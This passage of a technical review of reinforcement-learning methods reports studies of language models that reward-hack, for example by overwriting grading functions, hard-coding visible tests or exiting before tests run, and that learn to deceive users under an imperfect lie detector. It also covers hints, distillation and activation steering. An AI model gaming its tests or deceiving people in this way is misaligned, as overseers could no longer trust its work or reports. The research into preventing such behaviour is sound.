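Even when the test prompt encouraged hacking, the model hacked less after recontextualization than after ordinary training. With such a prompt, the hack score in the first experiment was 3.97 after ordinary training and 2.22 after sampling with a discouraging prompt and training with an encouraging one. In the coding experiment, the model hacked in over 60% of its answers after ordinary training and in under 35% after recontextualization. These results go against one commenter's suggestion that the model learns it can get away with hacking when the prompt invites it. If recontextualization merely tied the hacking to the encouraging prompt, that prompt should bring it back at test time.

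*Conditional misalignment* found that models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes looked well behaved on standard questions but became misaligned when the questions also had an educational framing. In the educational setting, those models had been trained only on bad responses, whereas a recontextualized model has been trained on mostly good responses under the encouraging prompt, so the prompt is a poor cue for hacking. The comparison is loose because *Conditional misalignment* measured broad misbehaviour and Azarbal and colleagues measured the hack itself.

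### Deception under an imperfect reward

The remaining experiment most closely resembles how developers train large models. Azarbal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO for about 300 steps. The reward relied partly on a lie detector that catches 70% of lies, and favoured lies the detector missed. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model deceived users under a neutral prompt, over three runs of each version.

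Ordinary training raised the deception rate by as much as 48.6 percentage points. Sampling with an instruction to be honest, then training with a neutral prompt, lowered it by 1.7 points. The two versions that sampled with either an instruction to be honest or a neutral prompt, then trained with an instruction to lie, did considerably worse. All three versions scored higher than ordinary training on a stricter reward that gives no credit for deceptive answers.

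Using the instruction to lie for both sampling and training did no better than using a neutral or honest prompt for both. This setup is inoculation prompting applied to on-policy reinforcement learning, and one reader of the results had expected it to protect the model.

Azarbal attributes this to two opposite effects of the instruction. It accounts for the lies, so each lie teaches the model less about how to behave in general, but it also makes the model lie more often during training. On fixed data, only the first effect exists, because the responses are the same whatever the prompt.

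In the toy model used earlier for inoculation, an instruction to lie weakens the push that each lie gives to the general tendency but makes lies more common, and these effects can nearly cancel. Before training, the model deceived in 11.2% of its answers under a neutral prompt and in about 88% when told to lie. The push from one lie is 1 − p, where p is the probability of lying, so it is 0.89 under the neutral prompt and about seven times smaller, 0.12, with the instruction. But lies are about eight times as common with the instruction, so the expected push per attempt, p(1 − p), is almost the same, at 0.099 and 0.106. This balance holds only at the start, because the expected push in the neutral run grows as lying becomes more common there. The toy model therefore predicts that the instruction should eventually help. Azarbal's explanation is probably right but incomplete, and something else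 must also have kept the protection from appearing.

Azarbal also says no one had shown that on-policy inoculation reduces the hack itself. In Anthropic's experiments, the model kept hacking but did not become more broadly misaligned, and *Shallow Beliefs* found the same with Llama-3.3-70B.

*Countdown-Code* is a counterexample, since its inoculated model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, almost stopped hacking once the prompt was removed. However, its rate of genuine solutions fell early in training and recovered only partly, whereas the rate kept rising when hacking was penalized directly. Another group trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which the model could overwrite the function that graded it. Some of their inoculated runs produced models that hacked little at test time, while others produced models that had learned the hack almost completely. Whether hacking persists without the prompt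 evidently varies between environments and between runs, so a single result could support either conclusion.

### A gain that came from clipping

Azarbal and colleagues later found that part of the benefit in the deception experiment had little to do with what the prompts said. GRPO clips the ratio of new to old token probabilities, and in their first version the two probabilities were computed under different prompts. If a token has a probability of 40% under the honest prompt and 60% under the instruction to lie, the ratio is 1.5 before the model has changed, which is outside a typical clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. When the response earned an above-average reward, clipping removes that token from the update.

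Clipping removed many responses from the update, so the model had less opportunity to learn anything, including deception. The researchers got comparable results when they imposed similar ratios on ordinary training and when they recontextualized with random instructions. They now recommend a different ratio, though they maintain that the meaning of the prompts still matters.

This weakens the deception result as evidence about using different prompts for sampling and training. It doesn't affect the experiments with GPT-4.1-mini, because they used supervised updates without clipping. The abstract of *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* lists four settings. In place of deception, it includes one in which models can overwrite evaluation functions, and it reports that recontextualization prevented the overwriting too.

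GRPO may also benefit less from the mismatch than fine-tuning on selected responses. Fine-tuning imitates every response it keeps, so an honest answer under an instruction to lie always pushes the model towards honesty. In GRPO, an honest answer with a below-average reward pushes the model away from honesty. This could be why training under an instruction to lie did relatively poorly in the deception experiment, while training with encouraging prompts worked so well in the first two experiments.

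### Costs

Any difference between the two prompts makes the responses off-policy, which can slow learning in methods designed for on-policy data. The mismatch can also teach the model to ignore instructions. At the start of the deception experiment, only about 25% of the responses were deceptive, but recontextualized training paired all of them with an instruction to lie. On a standard test of instruction following, the model scored 0.68 before training, about 0.65 after ordinary training, and about 0.51 after the worst version of recontextualized training. The losses were smaller in the sycophancy experiment (two or three percentage points) and for GPT-4.1-mini (about one).

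Recontextualized models are also less likely to misbehave when asked to. This is a problem when a developer needs a model to look for exploits, for instance to check a new training environment for loopholes.

Recontextualization can do harm when the reward is already good. With a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut the deception rate from 11.2% to 4.4% and raised the stricter reward from 0.92 to 1.90. Recontextualization, which used a neutral prompt for sampling and an instruction to lie for training, ended with a deception rate of 6.0% and a reward of 1.71. A commenter concluded that developers shouldn't use it when they are unsure whether training will produce the bad trait. Azarbal replied that the model still learned a good deal, and more than it does under regularization strong enough to prevent the hack.

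The same commenter suggested using a classifier that takes little compute to select the prompts where the method's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Azarbal doubted that this would solve the problem, since a hack that the reward doesn't detect may go undetected by the classifier too.

### Mallen's objection

Alex Mallen thinks recontextualization may be the wrong choice for a different reason. Mallen's argument for on-policy inoculation depends on the prompt having caused the hack. When a model hacks despite a discouraging prompt, something other than the prompt caused the hack, and switching to an encouraging prompt for training doesn't change that.

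Azarbal asked how the original prompt could matter, since the update depends only on the response and the new prompt. Mallen agreed that the update doesn't use the original prompt, but argued that the prompt affects which responses are sampled. An encouraging prompt might make one hack likely, such as hard-coding the visible tests, while a model under a neutral prompt is more likely to find another, such as stopping the program before the tests run. If the model trains on the second hack under the encouraging prompt, that prompt wasn't already making the hack likely. The update therefore has to make it more likely in some other way, plausibly by strengthening a general tendency to hack.

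*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how far a prompt explains a response by how much adding the prompt raises the response's log probability. Subtracting that rise from the reward implied by the training data gives what the model still has to learn. Suppose two hacks each appear 50% of the time in the training data, and the untrained model produces each 1% of the time under a neutral prompt. Each hack's log probability then has to rise by ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.9. If the encouraging prompt already raises the first hack to 40%, only ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.2 remains to be learned. If it leaves the second hack at 1%, it explains none of the required rise, and the full 3.9 remains.

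Azarbal called Mallen's argument a very clear story for how on-policy inoculation might do better, but the team's results count against it as a general rule. The argument implies that recontextualization needs prompts that describe the hack closely, yet in the first experiment, where the hacks were simple, the general request worked better than the specific one. For more complex hacks, *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* found that only a prompt built largely from the instructions behind the data eventually worked, which supports Mallen's argument.

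One of Azarbal's collaborators conceded that when a model hacks despite an instruction not to, it may reason that it knows hacking is forbidden and will do it anyway. Training on that reasoning could generalize worse than training on a hack the model believed was welcome, and changing the prompt for training may not undo the damage. The collaborator added that recontextualization could backfire in some situations, although its effects so far seem positive.

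Mallen's argument concerns how much each hack generalizes, but the number of hacks also matters. Suppose an encouraging prompt produces 60 hacks per 100 responses, and a tenth of what the model learns from each carries over to neutral prompts. A discouraging prompt produces 5, and six-tenths carries over. The totals are 6 and 3, so less hacking carries over with recontextualization even if Mallen is right about each hack. This advantage disappears once hacking under the discouraging prompt reaches 10 per 100 responses. Azarbal and colleagues worry that long training could cause this by making the model behave similarly under all prompts, though they have not seen it happen.

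As a fix, Mallen proposes sampling with a good prompt but rejecting any response that would be too unlikely under the encouraging prompt. This would remove hacks that are unlikely even with that encouragement. It would also tend to remove honest answers, which are unlikely after an instruction to lie, and training on those answers teaches the model to resist that instruction. To keep them, the trainer would have to apply the filter only to hacks, which would require a reliable way to detect hacks.

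## When success with hints or demonstrations carries over to unaided work

Mallen proposes filtering responses by how likely they are under a prompt other than the one used to generate them. Xia and colleagues make a similar comparison for hints. They argue that training on a solution should help the model when it later works without hints, provided it could plausibly have written that solution without one. Otherwise, the model may just learn to use hints.

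### Hint reliance

Their measure, hint reliance, is the difference between two log probabilities of the same response y to a task x, one with the hint c and one without it:

reliance = log p(y|x,c) − log p(y|x)

A reliance of 0 means the hint made no difference to how likely the response was, and 5.7 means the hint made it 300 times as likely.

The reliance of a hint, R, is the average over the correct responses the model writes with it. Let a be the success rate with the hint and u the rate without it. Xia and colleagues prove that

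R = log(a / u) + D

where D measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct responses. (It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) Since D is never negative, it follows that

u ≥ a × e^(−R)

The proof assumes that the model sometimes succeeds with the hint, and that the success rates with and without the hint belong to the same model with the same weights. Because of the second assumption, the formula relates the two rates only before any update. It therefore can't establish that training on low-reliance responses improves the unaided model, which experiments still need to test.

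Any hint that raises the success rate also raises log(a / u), so a useful hint always involves some reliance. A trainer can hope to reduce only D.

Suppose a model solves an equation in 1% of its attempts. It usually gets there by factoring, and occasionally by guessing an answer and checking it. One hint names factoring as the method and another gives the answer, and each raises the success rate to 50%. With invented figures, and treating each approach as a single response:

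| | No hint | Hint naming the method | Hint giving the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds by factoring | 0.9% | 45% | 5% |
| Succeeds by stating an answer and checking it | 0.1% | 5% | 45% |
| Reliance R | | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Lower bound on unaided success | | 1% | 0.17% |

The hint that names the method makes both approaches 50 times as likely, so D is zero. The hint that gives the answer makes stating and checking 450 times as likely, and D is about 1.8.

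The two hints give GRPO equally mixed groups, but training strengthens different habits with each. After training with the answer hint, the model is more inclined to state an answer early, and without the hint that answer is usually a wrong guess. The bound does not predict this. The unaided success rate before training is 1% whichever hint the trainer picks, and the bound's lower value for the answer hint is only a weaker guarantee.

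### Training a model to write hints

Xia and colleagues use reliance to train a second model that writes the hints. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, this model sees the problem, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The model in training then tries the problem eight times with each. A hint earns

reward = (1 − a^G − (1 − a)^G) × e^(−r/T)

The first factor is the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures. In the second, r is the reliance per token (counted as zero if negative), and T, set to 0.3, controls how heavily reliance counts against the hint. Hints that leak the answer get a penalty instead.

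They tested the trained models without hints on six maths benchmarks. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 21.9% after plain GRPO, 23.7% when the hint writer earned reward only for mixed groups, and 24.6% when the reward also included the reliance factor. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 41.1%, 42.7% and 44.2%. The reliance factor accounts for between a third and a half of the gain over plain GRPO. The differences are small, and some may be luck, because the reported scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks. Each training step also took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as plain GRPO.

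Penalizing reliance made the hints shorter and less algebraic. For a problem about the path of a moving intersection point, the hint writer trained without the penalty wrote a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and equations, and the model then succeeded in three of eight attempts. The hint writer trained with the penalty wrote an 18-word hint suggesting that the model introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, and the model then succeeded in one of eight attempts.

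In their other example, the problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, and the supposedly conceptual hint mentions "a result just above 25". The correct answer is exactly 25, so the hint nearly gives it away. Such a hint may survive partly because reliance is averaged over tokens, which can hide a leak that affects only a few decisive ones. If a leaked number adds 6 to the log probability of a 500-token solution, the reliance per token is only 0.012 and the reward falls by about 4%.

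### Who writes the hint

In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, the model being trained writes its own hints from a reference solution, at three levels of detail. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 4,500 very hard problems and tested it without hints. It averaged 54.1% after training without hints, 55.9–56.5% after training with hints from GPT-5, and 56.4–57.1% after training with its own hints, which it rewrote as training went on. Doubling the training at the middle level of detail raised the average to 58.3% with its own hints but left it at 56.5% with GPT-5's.

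Chen and colleagues found the opposite. All three models they trained did better with hints from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, than with their own. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, averaged 35.9% after GRPO, 37.5% with its own hints and 39.3% with o4-mini's.

The two results can be reconciled, because who writes the hints seems to matter less than whether they are updated as the model improves. Chen and colleagues' model wrote its hints once, before training. When the self-hinting researchers also fixed the hints in advance, the self-written ones did worse than GPT-5's at two of the three levels. Greater variety can't explain much of the benefit of updating, because using ten fixed hints per problem instead of one recovered only 0.9 points of a 2.9-point gap.

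Chen and colleagues also report that training with hints raises the limit of what a model can do. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama answered about 63% of questions correctly at least once in 1,024 tries after GRPO, and 95.2% after training with o4-mini's hints. But GPQA is multiple choice, so a model could get nearly every question right at least once by varying its guesses more, without knowing more.

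Hints can also hurt performance if given too early. Llama, given hints only for problems it had failed, scored 58.0% on a standard set of 500 maths problems when the hints began after GRPO had stopped improving it, and 56.1% when they were available from the start. Chen and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt and told the model not to accept it blindly, but the model often learned to repeat the answer without doing the reasoning, like the model in the example above.

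Whether the trainer should remove the aid before the update may also depend on how far the aided response is from unaided behaviour. Lu and colleagues did better by removing it, but in the self-hinting experiments, keeping the hint in the update gave 59.2% and dropping it gave 56.5%. Lu and colleagues' aids were instructions about how to approach problems, and their filter removed the tokens that depended most on those instructions. The self-written hints came from the solution to the particular problem, so dropping them trains the model to take steps that nothing in its prompt supports.

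### How much the hint reveals

Yu and colleagues break hints into separate pieces of knowledge, such as a theorem or a principle, and look for the smallest useful set. On eight maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model averaged 60.5% with no hints and 61.0% with every piece, nearly six per problem. A chosen subset of between two and three pieces raised the average to 63.9%, while a random selection of about the same size gave 61.2%. Finding a good subset is difficult because the pieces interact. When removing any one of several pieces improved accuracy, removing them together did worse than removing just one in roughly half the cases.

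After training with the chosen pieces, the model averaged 70.1% without hints. That shows substantial carry-over, but much of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general. JustRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a simple recipe, scored 68.6% without hints on the same benchmarks.

On the training problems, the hints also helped the model at least as much after training as before, even though its unaided accuracy nearly tripled. The chosen pieces raised accuracy from 22.4% to 33.5% before training and from 64.3% to 77.0% afterwards.

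*ADHint* gives longer hints on harder problems. Each hint is the opening of a stronger model's solution, up to 20% of it, in proportion to how often the model being trained fails unaided. A problem that this model fails in 75% of its attempts gets about the first 15% of the solution. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model averaged 58.6% when tested without hints, compared with 56.5% after GRPO, which used no hints in training. Raising the maximum hint length to 40% of the solution lowered the average to 58.0%, and raising it to 60% lowered it to 56.2%, slightly below GRPO.

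*ADHint* also reports a clear case where aided success failed to carry over. Hint methods usually put aided and unaided attempts in one group and compare their rewards. Aided attempts succeed more often, so they get most of the positive advantages. When *ADHint* trained a model this way, its reward on aided attempts kept rising while its reward on unaided ones collapsed, so tracking only the aided reward would have hidden the failure. The paper describes the model as getting better at completing text but worse at reasoning.

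### Learning from a teacher who knows more

A demonstration can be unhelpful even when every step is correct, because the demonstrator may have used information that the learner lacks. *RAIL* (2026) gives the example of a robot that navigates by camera but learns from a teacher with a full map. A policy given only the camera images cannot match all the teacher's decisions.

In a simple example, a goal is equally often behind each of two closed doors. The teacher knows which door is right and walks straight to it. The doors look identical to the learner, so the best it can do by imitation is to choose each half the time, and it fails half the time. It could always succeed by looking through a window first, but the teacher never needs to look, so no demonstration includes looking. Similarly, a written solution can leave out the checks and failed attempts that someone who didn't know the answer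 would need, if its writer already knew it.

Language models run into this problem in on-policy self-distillation. The student writes a response, and the teacher, often a copy of the same model with the solution in its prompt, supplies the probabilities that the student learns to match. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how much the solution helps the teacher. Starting from the student's failed attempts, a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher recovered a correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the student. On attempts that were already going well, the teacher's lead was only four percentage points. The teacher's probabilities therefore differ most from the student's at the points where the student can't infer the reason for them.

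The paper also proves that a student trained to match such a teacher can at best learn the average of what the teacher would do across all the solutions the teacher might have seen. In the two-door example, that average is the even split. This result predicts that training on the attempts where the teacher has the greatest advantage can make the student less certain.

*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) describes a related problem. A teacher that sees the whole solution gives probability to tokens that are unlikely under the student model, which can favour shortcuts over step-by-step reasoning. In *DOPD* (2026), giving extra information to the teacher alone helped slightly at first, but performance later declined. Giving it to both teacher and student removed the mismatch, but the student improved less than when neither had it, apparently because it learned to rely on the extra information.

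*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this work, ranks kinds of extra information by how much of the solution they reveal, and rates the most revealing as the riskiest. Chen and colleagues found the same order when they compared hints.

Later reinforcement learning can repair the gap, and *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes this remedy as common in robotics. But this training can strengthen looking through the window only if the student sometimes looks. That paper and *RAIL* prevent the problem earlier by training the teacher to act only on information the student can also obtain. The penalty on hint reliance has a similar purpose, but it only discourages dependence on the extra information.

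### How errors compound

Imitation can also fail even when the teacher and learner see the same things. Demonstrations cover only the situations the teacher reaches, so a learner that makes a mistake may end up in a situation that none of them covers, where another mistake is more likely.

For example, suppose a learner has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. In a 100-step task, it will average about 37 wrong steps, compared with one if it could recover immediately. In a 200-step task, it will average about 114, so doubling the length roughly triples the number of wrong steps.

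*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) cites a remedy from 2011, in which the learner acts and the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches. According to the paper, though, a language model agent may reach situations where the teacher can't give reliable advice either. The 77% recovery rate above shows the same limit, since the teacher had the correct solution and still couldn't rescue nearly a quarter of the student's failed attempts.

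Hints have an advantage over complete demonstrations in preparing a model for unaided work. A model that trains with a hint still writes its own steps, so it makes mistakes and practises recovering from them. Reading a complete demonstration doesn't give it this practice.

### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Developers often train a model on demonstrations before using reinforcement learning. Training on demonstrations can reduce the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. A model with low entropy writes much the same response every time, so it is less likely to find a rare success.

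Qu and colleagues saw this even with demonstrations that the model had mostly written itself. They took short openings of human solutions, let the model complete them, and trained it on the correct completions. Entropy fell and stayed low throughout the reinforcement learning that followed, and the model learned to solve fewer hard problems than with their own method, which puts the openings in the prompt.

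*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that adding entropy back indiscriminately doesn't fix the problem, because it spreads probability to tokens that make no sense. Its method encourages variety only at selected tokens, and the paper reports larger gains from later reinforcement learning. *Behavior Injection* also obtained larger gains, by adding examples of exploration to the demonstrations. So the harm comes partly from what the demonstrations contain and how the model learns from them.

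A model's score after supervised training poorly predicts its score after reinforcement learning. In *PriFT* (2026), ordinary supervised training produced a relatively weak model that reinforcement learning then improved a great deal. A variant called DFT produced a stronger model that improved less. The best final results came from a method that kept the model closer to its state before supervised training.

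Higher reward during reinforcement learning doesn't always carry over to new tasks either. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent from three starting points. The version that started with an expert's demonstrations earned more reward in training than the version that started with none, but did no better on held-out tasks. A version first trained on written critiques did about 5% better than both. The researchers suggest that the demonstrations taught the agent patterns specific to the training tasks, and that reinforcement learning then amplified them.

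Starting with supervised training appears to hurt more when the demonstrations are less like the model's own writing. Chen and colleagues first trained three models on the models' own correct solutions and then ran GRPO. These models ended 0.2 to 2.1 points below the ones that went straight to GRPO. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on human-written solutions to hard maths problems, which look quite unlike the model's own reasoning. Its score on the 2025 AIME competition fell from 46.5% to 6.0%. Reinforcement learning brought it back to only 26.6%, while two rounds of GRPO without the human solutions reached 56.0%. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, but it is hard to attribute a gap this large to those differences.

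Supervised training can still help. The review *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that it may reduce generalization, but that following it with reinforcement learning typically gives the best reported performance when the reward is reliable. Supervised training is also hard to avoid when a model almost never succeeds by itself. Its measured benefit can depend on how the model generates answers during testing. In *ADHint*'s experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, a supervised start followed by GRPO scored 44.3% when the model always chose its most likely next token, compared with 56.5% for GRPO alone. When the model sampled its answers at random, the supervised start gave the higher score, 58.5% compared with 57.2%.

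### Mixing expert solutions into the update

LUFFY, the method of Yan and colleagues, avoids a separate supervised stage by adding an expert solution to each group. The researchers behind *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* compared it with several alternatives on the same 15,000 problems. Each cell below gives the average on six maths benchmarks, followed by the average on two benchmarks covering other subjects:

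| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 / 22.5 | 37.8 / 46.7 | 65.8 / 64.3 |
| Supervised, on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 8.2 / 15.2 | 23.2 / 22.5 | 41.5 / 41.0 |
| LUFFY | 14.7 / 21.4 | 41.7 / 48.6 | 60.6 / 39.3 |
| GRPO | 21.9 / 33.1 | 41.1 / 47.4 | 68.7 / 64.5 |
| Self-written hints | 23.9 / 34.0 | 42.3 / 48.6 | 70.0 / 65.2 |

LUFFY slightly beat GRPO on one model and made the other two worse than they were before training. Qwen3-4B lost 25 points in other subjects, which looks like forgetting, since it could do those tasks before it trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. But some of the loss may come from responses being cut off before they reached an answer, because the tests limited them to about 8,000 tokens and models that imitate DeepSeek-R1 tend to write at length.

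The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) credits LUFFY's extra weight on unlikely tokens with preventing entropy collapse. On Llama, the self-hinting researchers saw the opposite failure with LUFFY, with very high entropy and wildly varying response lengths. LUFFY has done better elsewhere, for example beating GRPO by 52.5% to 50.0% in *ADHint*'s text-only maths tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An expert's solutions seem to help some models and disrupt others, and they can do more harm to a model that already reasons well in its own way, like Qwen3-4B.

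*ADHint*, which also trains on the supplied text, adds two protections. It reduces the influence of supplied tokens when the model's entropy on them differs greatly from its entropy on its own continuation. It also ignores the supplied tokens when the continuation does worse than the group average, so that training doesn't push the model away from correct steps. Removing the first protection lowered the average score from 58.6% to 57.0%, and removing the second lowered it to 57.6%.

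### Using the solution only to score

Xiang and colleagues never show the reference solution to the model being trained. The model works from the problem alone, and a judge, a copy of the model from before training, compares each attempt with the reference and scores its progress from 1 to 5. An attempt with the right reduction but an arithmetic mistake can still earn reward. In another version, the judge scores the attempt after each step, and every step after the first is rewarded for the change in score.

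Here the model samples and updates on the same plain prompt, which removes the gap between aided and unaided responses and makes hint reliance zero by construction. After a further round of ordinary reinforcement learning, the two versions scored 59.1% and 58.1% on the 2025 AIME. Starting with GRPO instead gave 56.0%, and starting with self-distillation from a teacher that saw the solution gave 55.6%.

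The method depends on a reliable judge. With the correct reference, a 4-billion-parameter judge mis-scored about 18% of maths attempts, giving wrong ones high scores or right ones low scores. The error rate rose to 39% with no reference and to 50%, no better than chance, with the reference for a different problem. In programming, where a reference made almost no difference to the judge, GRPO with rewards from running the code did much better than this method.

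Nearly all these studies measure task success, which does not show whether the model solves problems in the way the aid encouraged. Failure doesn't show this either, because a model may keep the demonstrator's habits but become less accurate, for example by imitating long solutions and running out of space before it finishes.

Xiang and colleagues come closer to measuring disposition by counting habits in the models' reasoning. After training with the judge's scores, the model verified its work, corrected itself and backtracked more often. Supervised training on the human solutions made it verify less, and GRPO changed its habits only a little. Self-distillation also increased several of these habits, but its model usually solved fewer problems than the one trained with the judge's scores. A model's reasoning habits can therefore change without a matching change in how often it succeeds.

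These counts compare the trained model with an earlier version of itself, not with a model using an aid, so they can't show whether the trained model kept a disposition that a hint produced.

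## Activation steering and guided decoding, which add nothing to the prompt

A hint or an instruction adds text to the model's context, so the behaviour it helps to produce can come to depend on that text. Activation steering instead changes the model's activations, and guided decoding changes which tokens it may choose. Both leave only the task in the prompt, so there is no added text for the behaviour to depend on. The behaviour might still depend on the intervention itself, and the main question is whether it persists once the intervention is removed.

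### Sampling with a push and updating without it

In Vector-Steered Policy Optimization (VSPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, a teacher model writes expert and elementary versions of answers from the model being trained. The trainer derives one vector per layer from these rewrites, keeps the strongest and scales it to a standard length. The model being trained then writes one response at each steering strength. Each response earns a reward for correctness plus a bonus for its steering strength, and the update changes the probability of these responses under the unsteered model.

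The bonus depends on the strength of the push, whether or not the response sounds expert. Suppose the strengths are −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, and all five responses are right. The rewards then differ only by the bonus, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1.41, −0.71, 0, +0.71 and +1.41, however small the bonus is. Five wrong responses would get the same advantages, so when responses don't differ in correctness, training depends entirely on the style bonus.

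Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects) and on MATH (competition problems). They then tested it with steering off. In each cell below, the first number is a language model's rating of how expert the explanations were, and the second is the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Expert, MMLU-Pro | Expert, MATH | Elementary, MMLU-Pro | Elementary, MATH |
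|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 / 44.0 | 26.5 / 75.1 | 26.3 / 44.0 | 26.5 / 75.1 |
| Supervised, on the teacher's answers | 45.0 / 66.3 | 43.1 / 74.0 | 21.4 / 64.9 | 22.4 / 73.9 |
| The same, then GRPO | 29.1 / 71.6 | 38.1 / 75.2 | 28.0 / 67.5 | 24.8 / 77.0 |
| GRPO with a reward for style | 30.6 / 63.5 | 27.0 / 75.2 | 25.8 / 60.1 | 24.3 / 73.7 |
| GRPO with a style instruction for sampling only | 30.5 / 59.2 | 39.8 / 75.3 | 26.1 / 52.9 | 20.1 / 76.4 |
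| VSPO | 64.3 / 75.4 | 46.1 / 83.6 | 12.4 / 73.7 | 19.9 / 84.5 |

The unsteered model took on the target style in both directions and lost no accuracy. The change was large on MMLU-Pro and smaller on MATH, where a simple instruction produced nearly the same elementary style.

The method also worked on two behaviours that are easier to measure. When prompts pushed the model toward a wrong answer, its accuracy rose from 23.6% before training to 64.2% after VSPO. With a vector for brevity, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 60.8% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, using about 2,350 tokens each. Training with a length penalty gave 59.1% and about 2,620 tokens.

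The results for supervised training followed by GRPO suggest why the style lasted under VSPO. Training on the teacher's answers had raised the expert rating on MMLU-Pro to 45.0, and GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers, brought it back down to 29.1. Evidently, a style can fade during reinforcement learning if it isn't rewarded. VSPO rewards the effect of steering in every group, so its results are for an aid whose effect is both sampled and rewarded.

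The row for the style instruction is harder to explain, because the style barely changed on MMLU-Pro even though the trainer again used the aid for sampling and dropped it for the update. One possible reason is that the instruction often failed. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen for expert explanations, some were more elementary than its usual ones. Prompted text was also much less probable under the original model than steered text, so it was further off-policy. Zhang and colleagues describe this baseline's objective as standard GRPO, so its reward may not have favoured the style.

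Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model that picks one response from a fixed list, that their method needs fewer updates than GRPO if steering raises the share of the target response enough relative to every alternative. A vector that does not do this may give no advantage. In their experiments, applying the same vector to successive checkpoints produced steadily more expert explanations, so the vector still had an effect as training progressed.

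### A push whose direction matters less

Zeng and colleagues use steering only to make the model's attempts more varied, whereas VSPO targets a trait that a person chose and named. They sort the differences in activations between right and wrong answers into three clusters and use the average of each cluster as a steering vector, which they update during training. Of the eight responses to each problem, the model writes two without steering and two with each vector.

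With steering off, the trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images, averaged 55.7% on six visual maths benchmarks, compared with 50.3% after GRPO. On six text benchmarks, also with steering off, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 30.3%, compared with 25.5%, and Qwen3-8B averaged 50.8%, compared with 49.0%. Each training step took 7% longer for the vision model and 1% longer for Qwen3-1.7B.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the three versions of Qwen3-1.7B with steering switched on:

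| Model | Steering off | Steering on |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.74% | 18.86% |
| After GRPO | 25.47% | 25.81% |
| After GRPO with steered sampling | 30.34% | 30.85% |

The last row shows that the model's skill does not depend on steering. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* defines a behaviour as conditional on a training pattern if it is substantially stronger with that pattern than with a range of prompts that lack it. The same comparison applies to steering, even though steering is not a prompt, and here the difference is half a point.

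The first two rows show that steering hardly improves a model that hasn't trained with it. The gain of nearly five points over GRPO therefore can't come from the model copying a steered version of itself that was already better at maths.

The controls support the same conclusion. When Zeng and colleagues reversed the vectors, so that they pushed from right answers towards wrong ones, the trained model still averaged 27.9%, 2.4 points more than GRPO. Random directions gave 27.8%. If training simply built the push into the model, reversed vectors should have made it worse. More likely, pushing in several directions produced a wider range of attempts, and reward then strengthened the ones that worked. In a separate test on 954 problems, a set of eight unsteered responses included at least one success on 54.1% of problems, compared with 56.5% for a set of two unsteered and six steered responses.

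This is some of the best evidence that reward determines what the model learns, since about half of the gain appeared regardless of the vectors' direction. The other half required vectors that pointed towards right answers, and could reflect either absorption or more successes to learn from. Zeng and colleagues also use importance weights, which reduce the pull towards the steered behaviour, so their method is less likely than VSPO to train the effect of steering into the model.

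### Leaving the push on during the update

Preventative steering uses a vector for the opposite purpose, to keep the model from learning a trait. The trainer adds a vector for an unwanted trait, such as making things up, while the model trains on a fixed set of examples, then removes the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less toward it. The method comes from work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits.

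In *follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. New facts look much like invented ones to a model, so training on them may make it more likely to invent others. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but also increased hallucination. Adding a hallucination vector during training and removing it for the test kept hallucination at its original level, about 20 out of 100, with 79% accuracy on the new facts. Subtracting the vector from an ordinarily trained model reduced hallucination equally well, but accuracy on the new facts was only 37%.

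Chen and Arditi then tried the method on harmless data, including medical answers that the model had written itself, which gave it almost nothing new to learn. Scores for sycophancy and hallucination still fell to about zero after training with the vector on. Training had apparently changed the weights to counteract the vector, and that change remained when the vector was removed.

The method is weaker when the examples themselves are full of the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on such data with vectors of increasing strength. Before training, the models showed the traits 4–34% of the time, and after ordinary training 89–100%. These are the rates after training at the highest strength, with the vector removed:

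| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
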